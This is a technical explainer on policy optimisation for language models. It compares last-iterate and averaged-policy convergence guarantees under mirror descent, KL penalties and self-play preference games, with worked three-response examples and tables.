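# Averaged policies and last-iterate convergence in policy optimisation for language models

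## Policies, iterates and convergence guarantees

Policy optimisation is the stage of language model training that adjusts an already capable model so that people, or an automatic judge standing in for them, rate its responses more highly. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Each round samples responses from the current model, collects rewards or preferences on them, and updates the model. A run of T rounds therefore produces a sequence of T models, from which the developer must choose one to release. Most developers release the last, a choice justified by theory for some training objectives. For other objectives, the classical theorems hold only for an average over the whole sequence, and the last model may be poor however long training goes on.

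### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out. For a given prompt the model thus amounts to one probability distribution over complete responses. Theorists call that distribution a policy and write it π, so that π(y) is the probability of response y. (The prompt stays fixed throughout and drops out of the notation.)

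This view shortens the mathematics but hides how large a policy is. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10^510 different responses of a hundred tokens each. Many of the theorems assume that the policy can be written out as a table, which is impossible at this size. Developers instead have a network's weights, which they can use to sample responses and compute the probability of any particular one.

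An iterate is the policy after a given update. The last iterate is the policy at the end of training, and a checkpoint is the saved weights of one iterate.

### Rewards and the KL penalty

The standard recipe begins with comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score r(y) that accounts for their choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

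P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

When two scores are equal, each side has a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The developer then trains the policy to earn a high expected reward without straying far from where it started. The measure of straying is the KL divergence, KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y)), which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as π puts weight on responses that μ considers unlikely. Here μ is the reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The objective is to maximise the expected reward minus β · KL(π‖μ), where β sets the strength of the pull. If the policy could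 be any distribution at all, the solution would have a simple form:

π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all responses gives probabilities that sum to one. The optimal policy is the reference policy with its probabilities shifted towards high-reward responses, and the shift is stronger when β is small.

### The mirror descent update

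The tilt need not happen in one go. Mirror descent, which Nemirovski and Yudin introduced as a generalisation of gradient descent, takes repeated steps, each of which follows the gradient while staying close to the current policy. With KL divergence as the measure of closeness, the method goes by the name of multiplicative weights update. Write u(y) for the payoff of response y in the current round and η for the step size. The next policy is the one that maximises

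η · Σ π(y) u(y) − KL(π‖πₜ)

Setting the derivative for each response to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to one, gives log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) = η u(y) + constant. Taking exponentials yields the closed form:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp(η · u(y))

The update multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of its payoff scaled by η, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This has the same form as the KL-penalised solution, with η in place of 1/β, but it keeps the new policy close to the latest iterate instead of a fixed reference.

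With a fixed reward, the updates accumulate, so after t rounds the policy is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(tη r(y)). A single KL-penalised optimisation with β = 1/(tη) would give the same policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most log(C)/(ηt), where C is the average over prompts of one divided by the starting model's probability of producing a best response. If the starting model finds a best response once in a hundred tries on every prompt, log(C) is about 4.6, and with η = 1 the shortfall is at most about 0.1 after 46 rounds. The bound applies to the current policy and requires no averaging.

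Exact updates of this kind are impractical for a real model because the rescaling requires a sum over all possible responses. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) describes one common substitute, in which the network is trained by squared-error regression to match the log-probabilities that the exact update would have produced. Each round then contains its own training problem, and an algorithm that must solve this problem nearly to completion every round uses nested optimisation. Any remaining errors carry into the next round.

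### When pooled preferences form a cycle

A reward model puts all responses on one scale, which cannot represent every pattern of preference. Suppose a third of the population ranks three responses in the order 1, 2, 3, another third in the order 2, 3, 1, and the rest in the order 3, 1, 2. Each person's preferences are consistent, yet two thirds prefer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. This is the Condorcet paradox. No set of scores can represent these majority preferences, because 1 would need a higher score than 2, 2 than 3, and 3 than 1.

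Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, barring exact ties, a reward function that agrees with every majority exists if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. In a simulation over all the ways a population can divide among the six possible rankings of three responses, they found cycles in about 6% of cases. They also prove that, if people draw their rankings at random from a particular family of distributions, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Real annotators often agree that a response is wrong, so they may well produce fewer cycles.

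Automatic judges can also have cyclic preferences. In tests on answers to long-form questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that GPT-4o violated transitivity at a rate of 4.7%, Llama-4 at 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 at 15.3%. These models are no longer current, so the figures are better evidence that judges can be cyclic than of how cyclic today's judges are. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers the possible explanation that a single model's choices mix several coherent orderings. Pooling repeated samples from the model could then create a cycle in the same way as pooling different people's preferences.

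### The preference game

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the single scale and work with the comparisons directly. Let P(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. The win rate of one policy against another is the average of this quantity when each policy supplies one response:

P(π ≻ π′) = Σ π(y) π′(y′) P(y ≻ y′)

In the preference game two players each submit a policy, and each receives the win rate of that policy against the other. The two payoffs always sum to one. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. Because the players' positions are interchangeable, there is an equilibrium in which both submit the same policy π⋆. Any policy wins exactly half the time against itself, and no opponent of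 π⋆ can improve on that half by switching. So π⋆ wins at least half the time against every other policy, which is the property that makes it worth training for. (Adding a KL penalty to the game moves its equilibrium, and the moved one no longer carries this guarantee.)

The equilibrium can be a single response even when preferences contain a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues give an example with four responses, in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them by a narrow margin. The equilibrium puts all its probability on the fourth. Ties aside, the equilibrium spreads its probability over several responses exactly when no single response beats all the others.

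The duality gap measures how far a policy is from an equilibrium. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, define it as the highest win rate any opponent can achieve against π, minus the lowest win rate π can have against any opponent. The same opponent achieves both, so if its win rate is m, π's win rate is 1 − m and the gap is 2m − 1. Finding m only requires checking individual responses, because a mixture's win rate is an average over its responses and cannot exceed the win rate of the best one. The gap ranges from 0 at an equilibrium to 1 for a policy that some response always beats.

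Mirror descent also applies to the game, except that the payoff of a response is now its win rate against the current policy, u(y) = P(y ≻ πₜ). The payoffs therefore change whenever the policy changes.

### A game with three responses

*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) compares training algorithms on an example with three responses, the fewest needed for an interesting case. Response *b* beats *a* 90% of the time, *c* beats *b* 90% of the time, and *a* beats *c* 80% of the time. Each entry below is the win rate of the row's response against the column's.

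| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| b | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

No population of people with consistent preferences could produce these percentages. Someone with a strict ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "b over a", "c over b" and "a over c", so across such people the three percentages could sum to at most 200. Here they sum to 260, which would require at least 60% of the judges to have cyclic preferences themselves. The game is a stress test for algorithms and does not model a realistic pool of annotators.

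No response beats both of the others, so the equilibrium has to mix. Let it give probabilities p, q and s to a, b and c. No response may win more than half the time against it, or an opponent would play that response. Nor may a response that the equilibrium uses win less than half, because the policy's win rate against itself, which averages over the responses it uses, would then fall below one half. If it uses all three, each must win exactly half the time. For a this means 0.5p + 0.1q + 0.8s = 0.5. Since p + q + s = 1, subtracting one half from every entry of the table leaves three short equations:

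- for a: 0.3s − 0.4q = 0
- for b: 0.4p − 0.4s = 0
- for c: 0.4q − 0.3p = 0

The second gives p = s and the third gives q = ¾p. The probabilities are therefore in the ratio 4 : 3 : 4, and the equilibrium is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11), or roughly (0.36, 0.27, 0.36).

In the COMAL experiment training starts from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Against this policy a wins 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 39% of the time, b wins 46%, and c wins 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 64%. The best opponent always plays c, and the duality gap is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. The same arithmetic for a few other policies gives a feel for the scale:

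| Policy (a, b, c) | Best opponent | Its win rate | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4/11, 3/11, 4/11) | none better than even | 0.50 | 0 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | c | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | c | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| always c | a | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| always a | b | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| always b | c | 0.90 | 0.80 |

A Bradley-Terry reward model does badly here. If it is fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair, it ranks c first, b second and a last, because c has the best overall record. It predicts that c beats a about 57% of the time, but the true figure is 20%. A policy that maximised this reward without a penalty would always play c. Its gap would be 0.60, more than twice the initial policy's.

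One step of mirror descent with η = 1 multiplies the starting probabilities by exp(0.39), exp(0.46) and exp(0.64). After rescaling, the policy is about (0.18, 0.48, 0.34). The gap shrinks slightly, but the probability of *a* has fallen even though the equilibrium plays *a* more than a third of the time. The update favours whatever does well against the current policy, and *a* does badly against one that plays *b* about half the time. Further steps circle the equilibrium without converging to it.

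### What a convergence rate promises

A convergence theorem bounds the duality gap after T rounds by a constant times a function of T that shrinks towards zero, such as 1/√T. How useful the theorem is for choosing a model depends on which policy's gap it bounds. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three guarantees about individual iterates. The older kind of guarantee instead bounds the gap of the average policy, the uniform mixture that gives each response its mean probability across the T iterates.

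In a hypothetical three-round run on the game above, each new policy is the best reply to the one before. The first round produces a policy that always plays c, the second produces one that always plays a, and the third produces one that always plays b.

| Guarantee | What the rate bounds | Value in this run |
|---|---|---|
| Last iterate | the gap of the policy after round T, for every T | 0.80 |
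| Random iterate | the mean of the T individual gaps | 0.73 |
| Best iterate | the smallest of the T gaps | 0.60 |
| Average policy | the gap of the uniform mixture | 0.07 |

A last-iterate rate is the strongest of the three guarantees about individual iterates. It holds at whatever round training stops, so the developer can keep only the final checkpoint. A random-iterate rate bounds the gap of a checkpoint picked at random from the T in the run, but only on average over the draw. A best-iterate rate guarantees that the run contains a good checkpoint but doesn't identify it. Finding that checkpoint requires estimating the gap of each candidate by finding its strongest opponent, which is trivial with three possible responses but hard with 10^510.

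The average policy and a random iterate both involve drawing a checkpoint at random, but the average policy draws a new one for every response, whereas a random iterate is drawn once and then stays fixed. If the released model is an iterate that always plays b, an opponent who knows this can answer with c every time. Against the average policy, the opponent needs one reply that does well against all three iterates, and no such reply exists here. For the same reason, the gap of the average policy never exceeds the mean of the individual gaps. A random-iterate guarantee therefore implies one for the average policy. The converse fails, because in the three-round run the average policy is nearly optimal while every iterate is bad. None of this applies to a weight average, which is a single network whose parameters are the mean of several checkpoints' parameters, because its response probabilities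 are in general not the mean of theirs.

Mirror descent's classical guarantee applies to the average of its iterates, as *Information-theoretic lower bounds on the oracle complexity of stochastic convex optimization* (2010) notes in its review of the method. In games, the guarantee is derived from a bound on regret, the payoff a player has lost over all rounds compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Mirror descent keeps the average regret per round over T rounds within a constant times 1/√T, and Munos and colleagues explain that such a bound gives a guarantee for the players' average policies but not for their latest ones.

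The function of T determines how much more training a better policy needs. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds at a rate of 1/√T, and twice as many at 1/T. At a linear rate such as 0.9^T (linear because the logarithm of the bound falls along a straight line), seven more rounds are always enough to halve it. The constant in front matters as much. Cai and colleagues call a rate uniform if one constant holds for every game of a given size, and universal if the constant may depend on the game, for instance on the smallest nonzero probability that the equilibrium gives to any response. In the three-response game that probability is 3/11, which weakens the bound only slightly. In a language model, where an equilibrium may include a vast number of phrasings, it could be so small that the bound is uninformative for any run of realistic length.

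Most of these rates also assume exact updates, while real training uses a finite sample of noisy comparisons. Zhou and colleagues argue that with such data, an algorithm can at best keep its rate and level off at a gap that depends on the amount of noise.

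## Deciding whether the objective calls for averaging

The last policy of a run can be worse than the average policy for three reasons. Noisy gradients keep pushing it away from its target. In a preference game, the opponent changes along with the policy, so the target moves. And when training enforces a constraint, such as a cap on unsafe responses, the algorithm keeps adjusting the constraint's weight (its multiplier) as the policy changes, which also moves the target. The case for averaging is stronger when the target moves, because shrinking the step size towards the end of training is a simpler remedy for noise.

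The target moves if a response's payoff would change under a different current policy. In the three-response game, *a*, *b* and *c* win 39%, 46% and 64% of the time against the initial policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). These win rates are a fixed reward if the developer freezes the opponent at that policy for the whole run, but they change every round if the opponent is always the current policy. A reward model that the developer retrains midway counts as fixed between retrainings.

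### Exact updates on a fixed reward

Write J(π) for the expected reward minus β · KL(π‖μ), and suppose for now that the developer knows every reward exactly. Mirror descent chooses as its next policy the one that maximises η · J(π) − KL(π‖πₜ). The current policy is one of the candidates, and its score is η · J(πₜ), because its divergence from itself is zero. The chosen policy must score at least as well, so

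J(πₜ₊₁) ≥ J(πₜ) + KL(πₜ₊₁‖πₜ)/η

Every round therefore improves the objective until the policy stops changing. Lan (2021), in *Policy Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning*, and Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, prove the same property for Markov decision processes, where each choice changes the situation for the next, as each token does in text generation. The proof is harder there because a token's value depends on what the policy will write after it.

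Steady improvement could still be very slow. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, show that with a penalty it is fast. Natural policy gradient measures a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, not by how far it moves the parameters, and for a policy stored as a table it coincides with multiplicative weights. When the whole response counts as a single choice, the penalised update is

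πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ηβ) · μ(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η r(y))

for any step size η up to 1/β. (Cen and colleagues use an entropy bonus, which is a KL penalty towards the uniform policy. Adding β log μ(y) to the reward turns it into a penalty towards μ. The update is the mirror descent step above, with that step's size relabelled as η/(1 − ηβ).) The optimal policy π⋆ is proportional to μ(y) · exp(r(y)/β), so taking logarithms and subtracting gives

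log πₜ₊₁(y) − log π⋆(y) = (1 − ηβ) · (log πₜ(y) − log π⋆(y)) + constant

The error in the log-probabilities shrinks by the same factor every round. This is a linear rate, and it holds for the last iterate.

With frozen-opponent rewards of 0.39, 0.46 and 0.64, the initial policy as the reference, β = 0.1 and η = 5, the error halves each round.

| Round | Policy (a, b, c) | J | Shortfall from the optimum |
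|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.20, 0.50, 0.30) | 0.500 | 0.048 |
| 1 | (0.10, 0.36, 0.54) | 0.537 | 0.011 |
| 2 | (0.07, 0.28, 0.65) | 0.546 | 0.0026 |
| 3 | (0.05, 0.24, 0.70) | 0.548 | 0.0006 |
| Optimum | (0.04, 0.21, 0.75) | 0.548 | 0 |

The average of the policies from rounds 1 to 3 falls short by about 0.0038, six times as much as the last policy does. Averaging hurts here because it includes the early, worse policies.

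Last-iterate rates also exist for responses that the policy chooses token by token. Lan proves that with a KL penalty and a large enough constant step, the error shrinks each round by a factor of γ, the discount factor, a number below one that scales down each later reward. Without a penalty, Lan and Xiao both obtain a rate of 1/T for the last policy. Xiao recovers a linear rate by dividing the step size by γ every round, so the step grows without limit. *Optimal Convergence Rate for Exact Policy Mirror Descent* (2023) notes that mirror descent with an infinite step is policy iteration, which switches at once to whichever action looks best. Increasing the step size therefore moves mirror descent gradually towards this greedy rule.

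None of these results requires averaging, but their constants get worse as responses get longer. When the developer must estimate values by sampling, Xiao's bound on the number of samples contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁸. If γ is 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of about a hundred tokens, that factor alone is 10¹⁶. Treating the response as a single choice removes the factor but requires a table too large to write out.

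### What noise costs the last iterate

Real training estimates rewards and gradients from samples, so improvement at every step is no longer guaranteed. Cen and colleagues show that small errors do limited harm. If every value estimate is within δ of the truth, the penalised policy converges as before until it reaches an error floor proportional to δ. Getting below that floor requires more accurate estimates. Lan keeps the linear last-iterate rate under noise by assuming that the variance of the estimates halves at regular intervals, which in practice would mean doubling the number of samples each time.

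With constant noise and no penalty, Lan's guarantee covers an iterate drawn at random from the run. For single-choice responses and a well-tuned constant step, its expected shortfall is at most

2ς + σ · √(2 log N) / √T

where N is the number of possible responses, σ is the size of the errors in the reward estimates, and ς is their bias. With N = 3, σ = 0.5 and T = 10,000, the second term is about 0.007. The bias term does not depend on T at all. If a reward model consistently overrates some kind of response, neither more rounds nor averaging will correct it.

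The same bound applies to the average policy. Expected reward is linear in the response probabilities, so the average policy has the same expected reward as a randomly drawn iterate. Keeping 10,000 checkpoints to mix them would therefore give no higher expected reward than picking one at random. With a KL penalty, the mixture does at least as well as a random pick does on average, because the penalty is convex. Mixing can still help in a preference game, as in the earlier three-round run.

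How much worse than the average can the last iterate be? The sharpest answers come from convex optimisation, where the objective F is a loss to minimise. Stochastic gradient descent moves a point x against a noisy gradient by a step ηₜ, then projects it back into the allowed set. Let D be the diameter of that set and G a bound on the size of the gradients. For steps ηₜ = c/√t, Shamir and Zhang (2012), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Non-smooth Optimization*, prove two bounds on the expected error:

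- average of the iterates: (D²/c + cG²) / √T
- last iterate: (D²/c + cG²) · (2 + log T) / √T

Setting c = D/G minimises the bracket, giving 2DG. For T = 10,000, √T is 100 and log T is 9.2. If DG = 1, the bound is 0.02 for the average and 0.22 for the last iterate, about eleven times larger.

Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2018) show in *Tight analyses for non-smooth stochastic gradient descent* that a better proof could not remove the logarithm. For every T they construct a convex function on which gradient descent with steps 1/√t ends with an error of at least log T/(32√T), even without noise. The loss on this function rises at every step. A short average helps little, since any weighted average of the last k iterates still has an error of at least (log T − log k)/(32√T). With T = 10,000, averaging the last 100 iterates removes only half of the logarithm in this bound, whereas averaging the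 last 5,000 removes more than nine tenths of it.

The factor of eleven still overstates what theory has established for a run of this length. At T = 10,000, Harvey and colleagues guarantee that the last iterate's error is at least 0.003, while Shamir and Zhang's bound puts the average's error on the same function at no more than 0.05. These bounds don't prove that the last iterate is worse than the average until log T exceeds 160, which takes around 10⁶⁹ steps. The constants are surely loose, and the last iterate may become worse far earlier, but a developer should not expect an elevenfold gain from averaging.

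The bad functions also have kinks, where the gradient jumps. Harvey and colleagues note that the last iterate achieves the optimal 1/√T rate on smooth functions. Expected reward has no kinks because it is linear in the response probabilities, but other parts of language model training can introduce them, such as the clipping in PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm.

### Why a falling step size resembles averaging

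When the optimum is at a kink, the gradient stays large however close the iterate gets, so the iterate keeps jumping back and forth by a distance that depends on the step size. Jain, Nagaraj and Netrapalli (2019), in *Making the Last Iterate of SGD Information Theoretically Optimal*, remove the logarithmic factor from the last iterate's error bound by shrinking the steps in stages. The step size is C/√T for the first half of the run, then halves for the next quarter, halves again for the next eighth, and so on. For T = 10,000, this means 5,000 steps at C/100, then 2,500 at C/200, then 1,250 at C/400. The proof shows that there is a good iterate before the halfway point and that the later, smaller steps cannot undo much of its progress.

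With C = D/G, the last iterate's error is at most 15DG/√T, or 0.15 in the example. That is below 0.22 but well above the average's 0.02, so at this run length the improvement is mostly in the rate of convergence. The schedule also requires the developer to fix T in advance. Jain and colleagues conjecture that no schedule chosen without knowing T can match it. If they are right, averaging has an advantage in runs that may stop at any time.

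The connection between the two remedies is easiest to see in the KL-penalised update. Suppose that round t supplies a noisy estimate r̂ₜ(y) of each reward, and let zₜ(y) stand for log(πₜ(y)/μ(y)). Up to a constant that rescaling removes, the update is

zₜ₊₁(y) = (1 − ηₜβ) · zₜ(y) + ηₜ · r̂ₜ(y)

With a constant step, z is a weighted mean of the estimates, divided by β, in which the most recent ones dominate. Their noise never averages out. With ηₜ = 1/(βt), every estimate ends up with the same weight, and the last policy is exactly

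π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(r̄(y)/β)

where r̄(y) is the plain mean of all the reward estimates. The averaging has taken place inside the last policy, and the developer needs to keep only that one.

In the three-response example, suppose the algorithm estimates each win rate from one comparison per round, so each estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.5. With β = 0.1 and a constant step of η = 5, the noise in z(y) has a standard deviation of 2.9, enough to multiply or divide a response's weight by 18. A constant step of 0.1 reduces this factor to 1.4, and the falling step reduces it to 1.05 after 10,000 rounds.

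Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Learning*, find a similar trade-off in a more general setting, where the algorithm learns values from the states and actions it encounters. Their guarantee holds on average over the run with a small constant step size, while adaptive step sizes give a guarantee for the last iterate that needs slightly fewer samples, by a logarithmic factor.

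A related identity holds for network weights. Call four successive checkpoints θ₀ to θ₃ and the changes between them d₀, d₁ and d₂. Their weight average is

(θ₀ + θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)/4 = θ₀ + ¾d₀ + ½d₁ + ¼d₂

An equal-weight average of the checkpoints gives the same network as replaying the recorded updates with linearly falling strength. *QAM* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to design checkpoint averages and works out where it stops matching actual learning-rate decay. A run with smaller steps would have visited different parameters and computed its gradients there, and the saved checkpoints do not contain those gradients. The resulting mismatch is second order in the step size. Better averaging coefficients reduce it to third order, and *QAM* proves that no method using only the checkpoints can do better in the worst case.

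Averaging checkpoints adds little when the step size is also decayed. Once the step size is close to zero, the late checkpoints are almost identical, so their average hardly differs from the last one.

### Assumptions that fail for neural networks

The convex theorems apply to the average of whatever vector the algorithm optimises. If that vector is a table of response probabilities, the average is the average policy. If it holds a network's parameters, the average is a weight average, and the theorem applies only if the loss is convex in the parameters, which it is not. Cen and colleagues remark that the penalised objective is not concave even for a single choice among a few actions when the probabilities come from a softmax over adjustable scores.

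The mirror descent results avoid this problem by working with the table directly, but a network cannot change one entry of the table without changing others. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, analyses how a gradient step on one response changes the probabilities of others, which depends partly on how similar the network's internal features are in the two contexts. Across different samples, the average cosine similarity was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. When features are this closely aligned, rewarding a token in one context also tends to raise its probability in unrelated ones. Both models are small, but any network generalises by sharing features across contexts, so larger models won't behave like tables either.

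Averaging plays a larger role in the theory of policies with shared features. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) treats policies whose scores are linear in a fixed set of features. It proves a convergence rate of about 1/T under weak conditions, using averaging. The linear rate requires stronger conditions on the features. Both rates hold only up to an error that depends on how well the features can represent the values.

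For a fixed reward, the reasonable default is to lower the learning rate to near zero and release the last policy. The support for this comes from tabular and convex results, in which decay removes most of the error that averaging would remove. No theorem proves the same for language models. A developer who had to stop a run before the decay has more reason to consider averaging.

The following guarantees hold when the policy is small enough to write out as a table or the loss is convex in the parameters.

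| Objective | Updates | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward with a KL penalty | exact | last policy, linear rate |
| Fixed reward, no penalty | exact, constant step | last policy, 1/T |
| Fixed reward, no penalty | noisy, constant step tuned to T | random iterate or average policy, 1/√T |
| Fixed convex loss with kinks | steps proportional to 1/√t | average, 1/√T; last iterate, log T/√T |
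| Fixed convex loss with kinks | steps halved in stages | last iterate, 1/√T |
| Preference game against the current policy | standard mirror descent | average policy |
| Reward under a constraint, with a changing multiplier | standard alternating updates | average policy |

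## Why the last policy cycles while the average converges

When a model trains against its own current policy, standard mirror descent guarantees convergence only for the average policy. For the multiplicative weights update, it takes only a few lines each to prove that the average converges and that the last policy can move further from the equilibrium every round. Both proofs depend on the normalising constant, the sum used to rescale the new probabilities so that they add up to one.

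### The last policy moves away from the equilibrium

Let uₜ(y) = P(y ≻ πₜ) − ½ be the margin by which response y beats the current policy. Subtracting one half from every payoff leaves the update unchanged, because rescaling removes any constant. The update is then

πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y) · exp(η uₜ(y)) / Zₜ, where Zₜ = Σ πₜ(y) · exp(η uₜ(y))

Suppose that the equilibrium π⋆ uses every response, as it does in the three-response game. Taking logarithms and averaging over π⋆ gives the change in the divergence from the equilibrium to the policy:

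KL(π⋆‖πₜ₊₁) − KL(π⋆‖πₜ) = log Zₜ − η · Σ π⋆(y) uₜ(y)

The sum on the right is the margin by which the equilibrium beats the current policy. It is zero because every response wins exactly half the time against an equilibrium that uses all of them, and so does every mixture of responses, including πₜ. This leaves only log Zₜ. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same cancellation to analyse a related update.

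Jensen's inequality, which puts the logarithm of an average at or above the average of the logarithms, now fixes the sign:

log Zₜ ≥ Σ πₜ(y) · η uₜ(y) = 0

The right-hand side is zero because any policy wins half the time against itself. The two sides are equal only if all the margins are equal, which happens only at an equilibrium. From any other starting point that gives every response some probability, each round increases the divergence.

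At the starting policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the margins are −0.11, −0.04 and 0.14. With η = 1, Z is 0.2 · exp(−0.11) + 0.5 · exp(−0.04) + 0.3 · exp(0.14) = 1.0046, and its logarithm is 0.0046. One round therefore raises the divergence from 0.122 to 0.127. The table shows the same run over sixty rounds. Its last column gives the gap for the average of all policies before each row's round, including the starting policy.

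| Round | Policy (a, b, c) | Divergence from equilibrium | Gap of the current policy | Gap of the average policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.20, 0.50, 0.30) | 0.12 | 0.28 | – |
| 10 | (0.23, 0.13, 0.65) | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 20 | (0.67, 0.09, 0.24) | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 30 | (0.33, 0.57, 0.10) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 40 | (0.06, 0.34, 0.60) | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 50 | (0.31, 0.03, 0.67) | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
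| 60 | (0.83, 0.05, 0.12) | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.06 |

The policy favours *b*, then *c*, then *a*, then *b* again, always moving towards whichever option beats the one it currently favours. The first full cycle takes about 35 rounds. The current policy's gap rises and falls within each cycle, so a fall can look like progress. At round 40, for example, the gap is lower than at the start, although the divergence has more than tripled.

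Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one is just as misleading. The round-20 policy wins 58% of the time against the round-10 policy, and the round-30 policy wins 59% of the time against the round-20 policy. Yet the round-30 policy wins only 45% of the time against the round-10 policy.

A smaller step slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it. For small η, log Zₜ is roughly η²/2 times the variance of the margins under the current policy, while the number of rounds in a turn grows like 1/η, so the growth per turn is roughly proportional to η. Close to the equilibrium of this game, each turn multiplies the distance by about 1.9 when η = 1, by 1.2 when η = 0.3 (about 100 rounds), and by 1.07 when η = 0.1 (about 300 rounds). Since log Zₜ is never negative, no schedule of step sizes can bring the last policy closer to the equilibrium, in this divergence, than the model training started from.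 Learning-rate decay therefore doesn't help here, although it is the simple remedy for noise on a fixed reward.

The argument assumes that the equilibrium gives every response positive probability. If one response beats all the others, the equilibrium always plays it, and the sum that was zero above is positive until the current policy always plays it too. If the step size is small relative to the winner's margins, this sum outweighs log Zₜ and the last policy converges to the winner. If the equilibrium mixes some responses and leaves out others, the policy can still cycle among those it mixes. Cycling is therefore a problem for prompts where no single response wins, and it need not affect other prompts.

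### The average policy converges

In self-play the policy's own payoff is exactly one half every round, so its regret after T rounds is the largest total margin of any response:

R = max over y of Σ uₜ(y)

Win rates are linear in the opponent's probabilities. The average of y's win rates against the T policies is therefore its win rate against the average policy, and the best opponent of the average policy wins ½ + R/T of the time. Since the duality gap is twice the excess over one half,

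gap of the average policy = 2R/T

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this route works for any algorithm whose regret per round tends to zero. Earlier methods trained two models against each other, which doubles the memory needed and can make training unstable. Swamy and colleagues show that one model is enough, because two copies that start from the same policy face the same payoffs, make the same updates and stay identical.

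To bound the regret, rearrange the update as η uₜ(y) = log πₜ₊₁(y) − log πₜ(y) + log Zₜ and add up the rounds. All the intermediate policies cancel:

η · Σ uₜ(y) = log(π_T(y)/π₀(y)) + Σ log Zₜ

No probability exceeds one, so from a uniform start over N responses the first term is at most log N. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on the exponential of a bounded quantity, limits each log Zₜ to η²/8, because the margins average zero under πₜ and lie in an interval of width one. Together these give

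R ≤ (log N)/η + ηT/8

The terms log Zₜ that push the last policy outwards are also the only ones here that grow with T. They cannot grow fast enough to spoil the average if the step is small. The best choice is η = √(8 log N / T), for which the gap of the average policy is at most

√(2 log N / T)

With three responses and a step of about 0.1, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.05 after T = 2 · 1.099 / 0.0025, or about 880 rounds. The bound is loose. For the sixty-round run above, with η = 1 and its uneven start, it gives 0.30, while the actual gap is 0.06.

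A clear winner makes the average converge faster as well. Swamy and colleagues show that if one option beats every other by more than a margin Δ, and no two of the others differ by more than Δ, the gap shrinks at a rate of N/(ΔT), up to logarithmic factors, instead of 1/√T.

### Long responses and short runs

Log N is a poor measure of how much a language model has to learn, because the model does not start from a uniform policy. Comparing the algorithm with an arbitrary fixed policy π, instead of a single response, replaces log N with KL(π‖π₀), the divergence of π from the starting model. The guarantee then covers only policies within a chosen divergence K of the starting model. If the step size is tuned to K and T, none of them beats the average policy more than ½ + ½√(2K/T) of the time. For a policy that always gives the same response, K is the logarithm of one over that response's probability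 under the starting model.

The table shows how many rounds it takes to hold each kind of opponent to a win rate of 52.5%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.05.

| Opponents covered | K | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| any of three responses, uniform start | 1.1 | 880 |
| any policy within divergence 10 of the starting model | 10 | 8,000 |
| a 100-token response whose tokens each had probability ½ | 69 | 55,000 |
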